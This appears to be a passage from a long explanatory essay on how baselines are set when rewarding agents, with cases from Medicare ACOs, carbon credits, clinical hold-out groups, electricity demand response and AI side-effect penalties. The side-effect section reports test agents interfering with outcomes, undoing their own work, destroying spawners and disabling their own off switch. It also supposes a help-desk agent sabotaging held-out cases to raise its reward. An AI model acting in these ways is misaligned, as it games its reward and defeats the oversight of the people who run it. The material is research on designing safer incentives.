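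For most patients, the risk score comes from the previous year's diagnoses. The 2026 scores therefore use 2025 diagnoses, which doctors had nearly all recorded by the time CMS announced LEAD. But more thorough coding during 2026 would raise the 2027 benchmark. If tests go well, CMS plans to start phasing in scores in 2029 from an AI model that depends less on coding, and to apply them to the base years as well. It may then relax or remove the limits on risk scores.

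#### How firm the promise is

CMS reserves the right to update its methods during the ten years. In the second half of the model, it intends to move towards standard regional rates that rely less on each ACO's past. If it estimates those rates from spending during the model, an ACO with a large share of its region will have some influence on them.

CMS also expects to change how it sets the benchmark for patients who sign up with an ACO themselves. It can't work out who would have signed up in 2024, so it uses what the current patients cost in the base years. Those patients all survived the base years, so the figures leave out the high costs that often come at the end of life. CMS therefore expects to use spending from the early years of the model instead. That should make the benchmark more accurate, but it would in effect rebase part of it, giving ACOs a reason not to save too much on these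 patients in those years.

The rule for suspicious billing is better designed. CMS can adjust an ACO's final account if billing for a particular item rises sharply and unexpectedly across a region or the whole country, so one ACO should not be able to trigger the adjustment alone. However, CMS has sole discretion over whether the conditions are met, and an ACO might reasonably want someone else to decide.

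The model has not started, so there are no results yet. CMS aims to settle the accounts for 2027 in the third quarter of 2028. Even good early results would be weak evidence that the commitment will hold, because the pressure to revise the benchmarks will be greatest once some ACOs have collected large payments for several years.

### Forest-carbon projects

Forest-carbon projects have used frozen forecasts for longer, with poor results. A developer who protects a forest first predicts how much of it people would otherwise have cleared, typically by extrapolating past clearing in a reference area. For years afterwards, the project earns carbon credits for the difference between this forecast and actual clearing. Companies buy the credits to offset their emissions, so a forecast that is too high lets them claim reductions that never happened.

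West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, checked the deforestation forecasts of 12 projects. For each project they built a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas chosen so that its earlier deforestation matched the project's. The forecasts consistently predicted more deforestation than later occurred in the synthetic controls. This was partly because deforestation had fallen across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years, which forecasts fixed in advance could not take into account.

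If a project forecast 1,000 hectares of clearing a year, similar areas then lost 400, and the project itself lost 350, it would receive credits for 650 hectares although it had saved only 50. The project would still have an incentive to protect more forest, because each extra hectare would earn the same reward as before, but buyers would be paying for 600 hectares that nobody was going to clear.

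In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues extended the comparison to 26 sites in six countries. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the projects with enough data, only about 6 per cent of the expected credits corresponded to real reductions.

Mitchard and colleagues (2023) disputed this in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, arguing that unsuitable data had produced poorly matched comparison areas and that calculation errors made it harder to find an effect. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2022) compared 40 projects with matched forest elsewhere and estimated that deforestation was 47 per cent lower in the projects' first five years. The forecasts could still have been too high, since a project can halve deforestation and still claim to have prevented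 several times more than it did. The evidence that many forecasts were too high is stronger than the evidence for the 6 per cent figure, which depends heavily on the choice of comparison areas.

Bad luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because developers often had some choice over the reference area and the forecasting method, and a higher forecast earned them more credits. Participation was also voluntary, so even if the forecasts were honest, the projects most worth starting would tend to be those whose forecasts were too high. LEAD has the same selection problem, because an ACO with an unfavourable benchmark can decline to join, or can leave later.

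Verra, the largest registry of voluntary carbon credits, has since changed its rules. For projects that improve the management of existing forests, it approved a method in 2022 that compares each project plot with similar plots in a national forest inventory. The baseline changes as surveyors remeasure those plots, so a regional fall in logging no longer earns anyone credits. For projects against deforestation, Verra kept the frozen forecast, but developers no longer make it themselves. Under a 2023 method, the forecast is based on data for the whole country or region, divided among projects using a risk map, and expires after six years.

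Matched plots make a project's income harder to predict, because the developer can no longer calculate at the start how many credits a given amount of protection will earn. Investors therefore bear more risk, which may stop some worthwhile projects from getting funded.

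## Measuring the baseline on a held-out comparison group

A frozen forecast can't follow changes that nobody foresaw, and a matched comparison such as Verra's forest plots is only as good as the match. A designer who decides which cases the agent handles has another option, which is to keep some cases away from the agent at random and use their results as the baseline. At the help desk, it could work like this:

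1. Keep a copy of an earlier version of the agent that no longer learns.
2. When a case arrives, let a random draw decide whether it goes to the agent or to the earlier version. Make the draw before the agent sees the case.
3. Judge both sets of cases by the same rule.
4. At the end of the round, subtract the earlier version's success rate from the agent's.

On average, the random draw gives both versions the same mix of easy and hard cases, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. The designer therefore needs no adjustment variables, and the agent has none to influence. Both versions also start handling new products and customers on the same day. If a faulty product lowers both versions' success rates by 8 points, the baseline falls by about 8 points in the same round. The agent's results never enter the baseline, so the agent gets full credit for any improvement.

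Unlike current copies of the agent used as peers, a frozen copy also stays the same when the developer updates the agent, so the improvement shows up in the comparison. But the frozen copy has no information about products launched since it was made. If a fifth of the cases concern new products and it solves only 30 per cent of those, its success rate drops from 60 to 54 per cent, and the agent gains 6 points for being newer. The designer can reduce this error by giving the frozen copy an up-to-date manual, provided the agent doesn't write it.

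### How many cases to hold out

The customers in the held-out group pay for the baseline, because they get the worse service. Suppose the agent solves 70 per cent of cases and the earlier version 60. Each held-out case then costs a tenth of a solved case on average. With n held-out cases, the standard error of the baseline in percentage points is

100 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

| Held-out cases per round | Standard error of the baseline | Solved cases lost per round |
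|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 10 |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 100 |

Halving the error means giving up four times as many solved cases. The loss also grows as the agent improves. If it solved 90 per cent of its cases, the first group would mean giving up 30 solved cases a round, and the second 120.

Holding out 400 cases to judge one agent that handles 100 makes little sense, but several agents can share one held-out group. If ten agents share 400 held-out cases, the loss is 4 solved cases per agent. The agents also share the baseline's error, so that error doesn't affect how they compare with one another.

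The designer can also average the held-out results over several rounds. With 100 held-out cases a round and a normal rate that drifts at random by 2 points a round, averaging the last four rounds works best, with a typical error of 3.1 points instead of 4.9 for a single round. Averaging doesn't bring back the ratchet, because the agent didn't produce the held-out results.

Errors in the baseline also make pay less predictable. At a success rate of 70 per cent, the agent's result over 100 cases has a standard deviation of 4.6 points from luck alone. Subtracting a baseline measured on 100 held-out cases in the same round raises this to 6.7 points, and subtracting one measured on 400 cases raises it to 5.2.

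The company can spare customers most of the harm by recording the earlier version's result and then passing any unsolved case to the agent. These customers lose some time but still get the better service. The second attempts shouldn't count towards the agent's reward, since the cases are harder than average.

### Risk scores that spoil their own data

Much of the theory of held-out groups comes from medicine, where a risk score estimates a patient's chance of, say, a heart attack. Such a score is a performative prediction because doctors act on it.

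Suppose certain patients have a 50 per cent risk of falling ill without treatment and a 10 per cent risk with it. Doctors see an accurate score of 50 per cent and treat them, so only 10 per cent fall ill. A new score trained on those records puts the risk at 10 per cent, so doctors may stop treating the patients who need it most. Repeated retraining might instead settle at a score of 30 per cent, at which doctors give a milder treatment than the untreated risk calls for.

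Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, propose withholding the score from a random group of patients, whose doctors treat them as they would have without it. The next version of the score uses only these patients' records. Patients who were scored but not treated can't replace this group, because their doctors had reasons for not treating them.

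To choose the size of the group, the paper minimises the total cost

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here N is the number of patients and n is the number held out. The average loss is k₁ for a patient without a score and k₂(n) for a patient whose score comes from n held-out patients. Loss could be measured by the number of people who fall ill. Holding out one more patient deprives that person of the score but makes the score slightly better for everyone else, and the best n is where these two effects balance.

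If k₂(n) falls towards a floor c as c + a/n, where a measures how much a small sample hurts, the minimum is at

n = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

A population four times as large needs a held-out group only twice as large, so each person's chance of being in it halves. This method is therefore more practical for a large organisation than for a small one.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare long-run strategies for when true risks keep drifting. They measure each strategy's excess cost relative to a score that always matches the true risk. This excess cost grows at least in proportion to the population if the designer never updates the score, or updates it using patients it has already influenced. With held-out groups, it can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the population size, so a population eight times as large has four times the excess cost. To achieve this, the designer must also update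 the score more often as the population grows, because drift between updates affects everyone who has a score.

These results assume that drift is gradual and that the loss rises with the squared error of the score. The paper's claim that no other method can do as well also assumes that hospitals don't record exactly which treatments a score prompted. If they did, a statistician might be able to work out the untreated risk without holding anyone out.

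#### The pre-eclampsia example

Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors use the ASPRE score to decide who should take it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine refitting the score every five years for a population of 5 million, with about 80,000 pregnancies a year, or about 400,000 between updates.

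One method put the best size for the held-out group at 10,271 pregnancies, or 2.6 per cent of all pregnancies, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A more flexible method gave 13,313, or 3.3 per cent. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over the five years was almost the same, 8,172 with the smaller group and 8,164 with the larger, so the exact size matters little near the minimum. A designer who is unsure should choose the larger group, because expected cases rise slowly when the group is too large but can rise quickly when it is too small.

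The paper gives two estimates of the rate of pre-eclampsia without a score, 2.2 and 2.35 per cent. At those rates, there would be 8,800 to 9,400 cases if no one had a score, so the score prevents roughly 600 to 1,200. The smaller held-out group would have about 17 to 32 cases that a score would have prevented. These figures are only illustrative, because Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues didn't have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more patients.

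The help desk needs far fewer held-out cases than a risk score does, because its baseline is a single average, while a risk score has to distinguish between thousands of individual patients.

### Is it fair to hold people out?

An extra 17 to 32 cases may be a small harm compared with the several hundred prevented, but the women who bear it have not agreed to it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses whether this is acceptable.

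A doctor should act in the interest of their current patient, which means using a score known to help. But if every doctor does this, the score can't be updated safely and later patients get worse care. A regulator responsible for all patients would therefore prefer to hold out a random group of patients from the score. These patients can still have every treatment, and their doctors still judge their risk in the usual way.

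Clinical trials usually rest on equipoise, meaning that experts don't know which treatment is better. Here they do know that using the score is better, because a useless score wouldn't be worth updating. Chislett and colleagues reply that a trial is meant to produce knowledge, whereas a held-out group preserves a benefit that would otherwise decay. This explains why the group is useful, but it doesn't reduce the loss to someone in it, so the argument works only if that loss is small.

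Doctors could ask patients for consent before withholding a risk score. In the UK, they don't need consent to use a score, and the law doesn't necessarily require consent to train one on patient records. But patients who don't know that a helpful score is being withheld might reasonably expect doctors to use it. However, volunteers differ from other patients, so a score trained on them would be less accurate, especially for groups that rarely volunteer. The volunteers would also bear all the risk.

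A third option is to hold out whole hospitals or districts at random. Doctors then treat all their patients alike, but the quality of care depends on where people live, and a few districts may not represent the country.

Chislett and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the score, and contrast two examples. SPARRA, used in Scotland, predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Doctors have time to notice problems in other ways, so withholding the score probably does little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can kill quickly. They would rule out a held-out group for this model even with consent, because the patients are too ill to give it freely and a missed warning could be fatal. Unfortunately, an inaccurate score also does the most harm in such cases.

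A help desk has the same problem on a smaller scale. Waiting longer for a new password is a nuisance, but a customer whose medical device has failed needs the best available help. The company should remove urgent cases before the draw and exclude them from both success rates. If it removed them only from the held-out group, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### Control groups in California's electricity market

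Electricity markets offer evidence on how accurate held-out baselines are in practice. California ISO, the state's grid operator, used to rely on the ten-day average described earlier, which customers can inflate and which poorly predicts air conditioning use on unusually hot days. California ISO's *Baseline Accuracy Work Group Proposal* (2017) therefore recommended control groups as an alternative. Firms that enrol customers would leave some of them out of each event and use those customers' consumption as the baseline.

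Bode and Ciccone (2017) tested the idea in *Baseline Accuracy Assessment*, using data from air-conditioning programmes. They picked days with no event, treated them as event days, and compared each baseline with what customers actually used. In the table, bias is the average error, and typical error is how far off the baseline usually is on a single occasion.

| Customers | Existing average of own past use: bias / typical error | Best proposed average of own past use: bias / typical error | Control group: bias / typical error |
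|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, Pacific Gas & Electric | −13.1% / 17.9% | −4.0% / 8.6% | +0.4% / 5.1% |
| Businesses, Southern California Edison | +2.8% / 7.4% | same as existing | −0.6% / 5.6% |
| Businesses, San Diego Gas & Electric | +0.9% / 4.1% | −0.1% / 4.0% | +0.1% / 3.7% |

A small error in the baseline can cause a large error in the reward. If homes cut their use from 100 units to 80 but the baseline is 13.1 per cent too low, the measured saving is 6.9 units instead of 20.

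Control groups of more than about 200 customers were more precise than averages of past use, and groups of 500 were more than twice as precise. Smaller groups were usually less precise than the averages. The weekend results were also less convincing. For Southern California Edison's businesses, the control group's typical error was 19.9 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for an average of past days, although these tests used only three days. Bode and Ciccone didn't test control groups for large industrial customers, because there were too few of these customers and they differed too much.

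A control group also has an advantage when events are frequent, because it provides a new baseline for each event, whereas an average of ordinary days requires enough recent days without events.

#### The proposed rules

Bode and Ciccone recommended the following rules, subject to approval by FERC:

- The control group must have at least 150 customers.
- On earlier days without events, the average use of the other customers must be within 5 per cent of the control group's, and the two must also move together closely from hour to hour.
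- The firm must tell California ISO in advance which customers are in the control group. It may change the group each month, but only before that month's events.
- The firm must repeat the comparison every two months, or every month if the number of customers changes by more than 10 per cent.
- It must keep the data and the code for the random draw for three years, so that California ISO can check the results.

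After an event, the firm subtracts the participating customers' average use from the control group's and multiplies the difference by the number of participants. If 1,000 participants use an average of 2.0 kW each and the control group averages 2.6 kW, the saving is 600 kW.

These rules stop an individual customer from inflating its own baseline, but they don't fully prevent the firm from inflating the baseline. The market pays the firm, which has contact with both groups. If the firm controlled both groups' thermostats, it could cool the control group's homes a little more during events, which would raise the baseline. The required comparison wouldn't detect this because it leaves out event days. An auditor would have to look at the commands the firm sent to the control group.

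The recommendations also allow the firm to scale the baseline by up to 40 per cent to match the participants' use in certain hours before and after the event. This corrects for chance differences between the groups, but it makes the baseline depend on the participants' behaviour again. For an event from 3 to 6 in the afternoon, those hours are 11 to 1 and 8 to 10. If participants used 10 per cent more electricity in those hours, the baseline would rise by 10 per cent. Their measured saving would rise from 20 to 30 per cent of the original baseline, and the firm would be paid 50 per cent more. A larger control group would reduce chance differences without letting participants' behaviour affect the baseline.

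### When good habits hide the improvement

Averages of past use can also hide real savings. Todd, Cappers and colleagues (2019), in *Spillover as a cause of bias in baseline evaluation methods*, studied a randomised experiment in Sacramento, California. Some households paid 75 cents per kWh between 4 and 7 pm on about a dozen critical days each summer, and slightly less than usual the rest of the time. Others stayed on the normal tariff and were the control group.

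Todd and colleagues also computed a baseline for each household on the new tariff from the four days of highest use among its last five ordinary days, adjusted for its use earlier on the critical day. The saving estimated this way was only 39 per cent of the true saving among households that the utility had put on the tariff by default, and 46 per cent among those that had chosen it.

Much of the gap arose because households also saved electricity on ordinary days, which lowered the baseline. For example, a household might set its thermostat higher every afternoon to avoid missing a critical day, or get used to starting the dishwasher after 7. Todd and colleagues call this effect spillover, and estimate that it accounted for 0.12 of the 0.21 kWh per hour average error in the default group, and 0.26 of 0.33 in the group that had volunteered.

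A baseline from before the tariff began was closer to the truth on average, with errors of 0.09 and 0.10 kWh. But it was off by a similar amount on individual days, and the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant.

In the Anaheim experiment described earlier, a baseline from the participants' own use exaggerated the savings almost sevenfold. The Sacramento result probably differed partly because households there gained nothing from a higher baseline, since the utility charged them for what they used. In *Identifying Effective Demand Response Program Designs for Residential Customers*, Gattaciecca, Trumbull and colleagues (2020) studied how much people saved at different baseline levels and found that customers who are paid against a baseline do respond to it. An average of someone's own past can therefore be too high or too low, and a designer needs a control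 group to find out which.

### How held-out groups fail

#### The agent affects the held-out cases

Spillover can also reach people outside the scheme. Households in the Sacramento scheme might have told neighbours in the control group how to save electricity, in which case the comparison would have understated the effect.

At the help desk, the agent and the earlier version might share a library of instructions. If the agent writes an article that helps both solve five more cases per hundred, the baseline rises by five and the agent gets no reward for it. If the agent deletes a useful article whose content it remembers, only the earlier version solves fewer cases, so the agent's reward goes up. The designer should give the earlier version its own copy of the library and reward the agent separately for writing useful articles.

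Doctors can cause the same problem without meaning to. After using a risk score for a while, they may learn which patients it tends to pick out and apply that knowledge to patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having separate doctors treat the two groups, or holding out whole clinics.

Holding out whole units makes the baseline less precise than holding out the same number of separately drawn cases. Suppose the help desk holds out eight offices with 50 cases each, and results within an office have a correlation of 0.02. The baseline's variance is then 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98 times as large as with 400 separately drawn cases, and its standard error rises from 2.4 points to 3.4.

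To test for contamination, the designer can switch the agent off in one office for a few rounds. If the earlier version's success rate there changes relative to its success rate elsewhere, the agent was probably affecting the held-out cases.

#### The agent learns which cases are held out

Secrecy matters if the agent does any work on a case before the earlier version takes over. An agent that summarises every incoming case could write careless summaries for the held-out ones. The simplest solution is to draw the held-out cases after the summaries are finished. Where that isn't possible, the designer can try to make the groups look alike. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest giving held-out patients a score too, based on expert opinion instead of data, so that doctors can't tell who is in which group.

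Checking the draw can show whether someone has interfered with it. If half of all cases are hard, a random group of 100 should contain about 50 hard ones, with a standard deviation of 5. A group with 65 would be very suspicious. The designer should also compare the groups' summaries and waiting times, because an agent may treat the groups differently even after a fair draw.

#### People refuse to go without

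People become less willing to do without the agent as it improves. METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems, ran into this problem when it measured how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers.

METR's first experiment used data from early 2025 and had 16 developers, according to Fortune. It found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks without AI served as the held-out group.

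In February, METR (2026) reported that the new results were unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

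In the raw results, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 per cent less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones people expected AI to help most.

The help desk could lose half of the measured improvement in this way. Suppose the agent solves 70 per cent of all cases, while the earlier version solves 65 per cent of simple cases and 45 per cent of complicated ones. If three quarters of cases are simple, the earlier version solves 60 per cent overall. If every customer with a complicated case insists on the agent, only simple cases remain in the held-out group. The baseline then rises to 65 per cent, and the agent's measured advantage falls from 10 percentage points to 5.

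The designer can spot this by checking how many people leave each group after the draw and what kinds of cases they have. A common correction is to keep everyone in the group the draw assigned them to, then divide the difference in success rates by the share who accepted the assignment. In this example, the held-out group's success rate, including the customers who switched to the agent, would be 66.25 per cent. The difference of 3.75 points, divided by 0.75, is 5 points. This is the correct improvement for customers who accepted the earlier version, but it doesn't measure the improvement for those who refused it. The correction also doesn't help when people withhold cases before the draw, as METR's developers did.

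METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which should persuade more people to comply. It could also give developers fixed tasks so that they can't choose which to submit, but those tasks may differ from their real work. Another option is to randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more people to detect the same effect.

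## Simulating what would have happened without the agent

A company can pass some of its help-desk cases to an earlier version of the agent, but a robot that tidies one house has no second house for comparison. The designer has to work out what the house would look like without the robot, usually with a simulation.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, took up this problem in the late 2010s. They wanted to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without having to list every possible side effect. One solution was to charge the agent for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the reward as

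reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the environment, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the penalty. Here the baseline is a state of the world, not a number of solved cases. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it serves to measure the agent's impact and not to judge its performance.

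Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. Designers have mainly considered three baselines for step t:

| Name | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world as the agent found it |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = Iᵗ(s₀), or I applied t times | The world if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = I(sₜ₋₁) | The world if the agent had skipped only its last action |

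### Two conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show what behaviour each baseline encourages. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses points once the sushi is gone, so it takes the dish off the belt and the person goes hungry. This is called interference because the agent blocks a change it did not cause.

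The inaction baseline removes this motive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates a problem in a second world, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the simulated world without the agent, so the agent keeps incurring a penalty for the difference between an intact vase and a broken one.

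Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step the vase stays intact after it would have broken, and the vase would have broken with 15 steps to go. An agent that collects its 50 points and keeps the vase safe ends up with 35. An agent that collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back, so that the vase breaks three steps late, ends up with 47. Undoing its own useful work in this way is called offsetting.

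Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise baseline, which removes this motive too. The agent is penalised once, when it lifts the vase. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in the baseline as well, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

However, this baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline too, so the agent is never penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both the actual world and the baseline further into the future, assuming that the agent does nothing more, and penalise the predicted damage immediately. In their formula, lasting damage that begins k steps later counts for γᵏ of its full weight, where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, damage that begins after 100 steps counts for 37 per cent of its full weight.

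### Why independence is not enough

The agent can't change the starting state or what would have happened if it had never acted, so both baselines are independent of its behaviour. Both still gave it a reason to behave badly.

A frozen forecast at the help desk doesn't have this problem, because the reward there is a plain difference. But a penalty on distance turns the baseline into a target. If the company rewarded the agent for staying close to 60 cases, the agent would stop at 60, and an error in the baseline would change how much work it did.

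The stepwise baseline isn't independent, because it starts from a state that the agent's earlier actions helped to produce. It includes the effects of each action one step later, much like a help-desk baseline with λ = 1. The designer wants this for the rescued vase, because the agent has finished its task and the baseline should include the result.

### What the trained agents did

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents with each baseline and several measures of distance. Their preferred measure, relative reachability, asks how much harder it has become to reach each possible state than it would be from the baseline, then averages over all states. Breaking a hundred vases therefore costs more than breaking one. With a version that also counts delays in reaching a state, the results were:

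| Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi on the belt | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps the rescued vase safe | yes | no | yes |
| Moves a box without trapping it in a corner | yes | yes | yes |

The choice of distance measure also mattered. Agents using a cruder measure, which gave every irreversible change the maximum penalty, trapped the box whatever the baseline. A version of relative reachability that penalised only irreversible losses stopped the agent from putting the vase back, even with the inaction baseline. Lifting the vase was reversible and so carried no penalty for the agent to undo. But this version also ignores damage that someone could repair.

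In a further test, agents that used the inaction baseline disabled their own off switch when the penalty covered only lost options. Penalizing gained options as well prevented this, but it also discourages useful changes.

The failures in these experiments are stronger evidence than the successes, because Krakovna and colleagues judged each penalty at its best setting. They tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true wishes, which the agent could not see. A designer outside a test world usually has no such score, and a penalty that succeeded here might fail at a setting chosen without one.

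### When the agent should undo its work

Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argued against the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

Suppose the agent loses 4 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the effort of closing the door. With the stepwise baseline, it loses the 4 points when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts that the vase will break if the agent does nothing more. Closing the door doesn't restore those points, so the agent leaves it open. With the inaction baseline, the agent loses the 4 points only if the vase breaks, so it closes the door and loses 1 point instead.

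Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the inaction baseline. To keep the agent from undoing its task, they suggested rewarding every state in which the task is complete. If the agent earned 5 points for every step the vase was safe, it would no longer put the vase back on the belt to avoid losing 1 point per step.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give three objections to continuing to reward an agent for a finished task. A reward large enough to protect the finished task may also make the agent ignore the harm that comes with it. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state. An agent that keeps earning points after completing its task also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

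One proposal is to use a map of causes and effects instead. The agent would not undo the effects of reaching its goal, but it could undo everything else. It could then close the door while keeping the rescued vase safe. But someone has to draw the map, and the method needs a definite goal.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that undoing a change is often harmless soon after it is made but can later hurt people who have come to rely on it. If a robot puts up a garden fence and removes it a year later, the neighbours may have bought a dog in the meantime. One compromise is to start the simulation at the beginning of the agent's current plan. The agent then has a reason to clean up during the plan but not to reverse changes from long ago. However, harm that appears after the plan ends can still escape the penalty.

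This debate is not settled. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction.

The 2020 paper also tested a new method that gave the agent points for future tasks it could still complete, but only if those tasks would also have been possible had it done nothing. The agent never took the sushi under this condition, but took it in every episode when the condition was removed. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the condition removes the agent's motive to interfere if nothing in its world happens by chance. A version that estimated the points with a neural network was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent that received no such points.

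Their agents estimated the inaction baseline from what had happened when they did nothing. In states where they had never tried this, they assumed that nothing would change. This gave similar results to an exact simulation in these small worlds. But the estimate depends on the agent's behaviour, even though the true inaction baseline does not. For example, if an agent never waits beside a conveyor belt, the belt will be stationary in its baseline.

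### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues also object that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway stops steering, the car will probably crash, so the world simulated for the stepwise baseline contains a crash at almost every step. Krakovna and colleagues already noticed in 2018 that such an agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. It might even conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action. Starting the simulation earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

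The 2020 paper replies that the baseline should represent what happens by default and need not be safe, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes. This works for the person eating sushi but is unconvincing for a driver, whose decision to stop steering would cause the crash.

The designer could replace inaction with a sensible routine, such as following the road, but would need a different routine for each kind of task. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes something similar for software agents. A contract assigns a safe default to each action in advance. For example, the default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed deletion. The agent then pays

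charge = max(0, risk of the action − risk of the default)

The operator can't choose the default after seeing the charge, so can't pick one to make the action look harmless. But the comparison starts from the current state, as with the stepwise baseline, and the agent gets no refund for an action that reduces risk. The working paper contains proofs but no experiments; Chen leaves those to a companion paper.

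### Simulating a chaotic world

Even if the designer knows what inaction means, a simulation may be unable to predict its results. In a chaotic environment, a tiny change can soon have large effects. An agent that moves one step may alter next month's weather, and a comparison with one simulated world can't distinguish this from real damage. Lindner and colleagues warn that a strong penalty will stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one won't prevent harm.

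Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a test on a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. Some levels also have "spawners", which create new living cells at random. To score an agent, they let the world run for another 1,000 steps after the agent finished, did the same for a copy of the world in which the agent had never acted, and compared the average patterns.

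Even when the agent had disturbed nothing, the two averages differed by about 10 per cent of the usual number of randomly generated cells. The error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 100,000 steps. Averaging over time also works only because these patterns, unlike a burnt-down house, soon settle down or keep regrowing.

Wainwright and Eckersley used this baseline only for scoring. For training, they tried a penalty based on the starting state, which needs no simulation. In levels with spawners, the agents tended to destroy the spawners to stop new patterns from forming, which is another form of interference. In a navigation task, even mild penalties almost completely stopped agents from finding the exit, without making them safer.

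Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the agent, so that random disturbances average out. But averages can hide what the agent did. Suppose a vase survives on half of all days, whether a robot vacuums or stands still. Vacuuming might make no difference, or it might save the vase whenever it would otherwise have broken and break it whenever it would otherwise have survived. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a penalty based on them would be zero. *WhatIf* (2026) proves that two models can agree on the probabilities for every action and still disagree about an action's effect on a particular occasion.

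The 2020 paper therefore says the baseline should include the same chance events as the real run. If a visitor was going to knock over the vase today, the vase should break in the baseline too. A designer can do this in a simulator by reusing the same random numbers, but the real world has no record of random numbers to reuse.

### Recovering the luck from what happened

Recent work tries to infer the chance events behind an outcome from the outcome itself. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) considers a car that emerges from a side street during a recorded drive. A model given only the recording from before the car appears can't predict its arrival, so its simulation of what would have happened if the driver had accelerated may leave the car out. The model must first use the rest of the recording to infer what was hidden.

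*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer such questions by itself, however much data it has. It offers a simple correction for short steps:

outcome without the action = actual outcome + (prediction without the action − prediction with it)

Suppose a boat runs its engine and moves 7 metres. A model that doesn't account for the current predicts 5 metres with the engine and 0 without it. The boat's estimated movement without the engine is 7 + (0 − 5) = 2 metres, which is the drift from the current.

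On four simulators, the predictions explained 38 to 46 per cent of the variation before the correction and 86 to 96 per cent after it. A fifth simulator, with an underwater vehicle, needed sixteen times more data to reach 90 to 94 per cent.

The method assumes that the engine and the current push the boat independently. If weeds halve the engine's thrust and there is no current, the boat moves 2.5 metres instead of 5, and the formula wrongly implies that it would have drifted 2.5 metres backwards with the engine off. The error limit also grows with the square of the step's length, so the method suits the stepwise baseline much better than an inaction baseline that may have to cover months.

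### Side effects of language-model agents

Similar penalties have begun to appear in work on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another that could harm an absent team. Penalising this harm reduced how often it occurred in favours designed as traps, from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of all requested favours that the agents did, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

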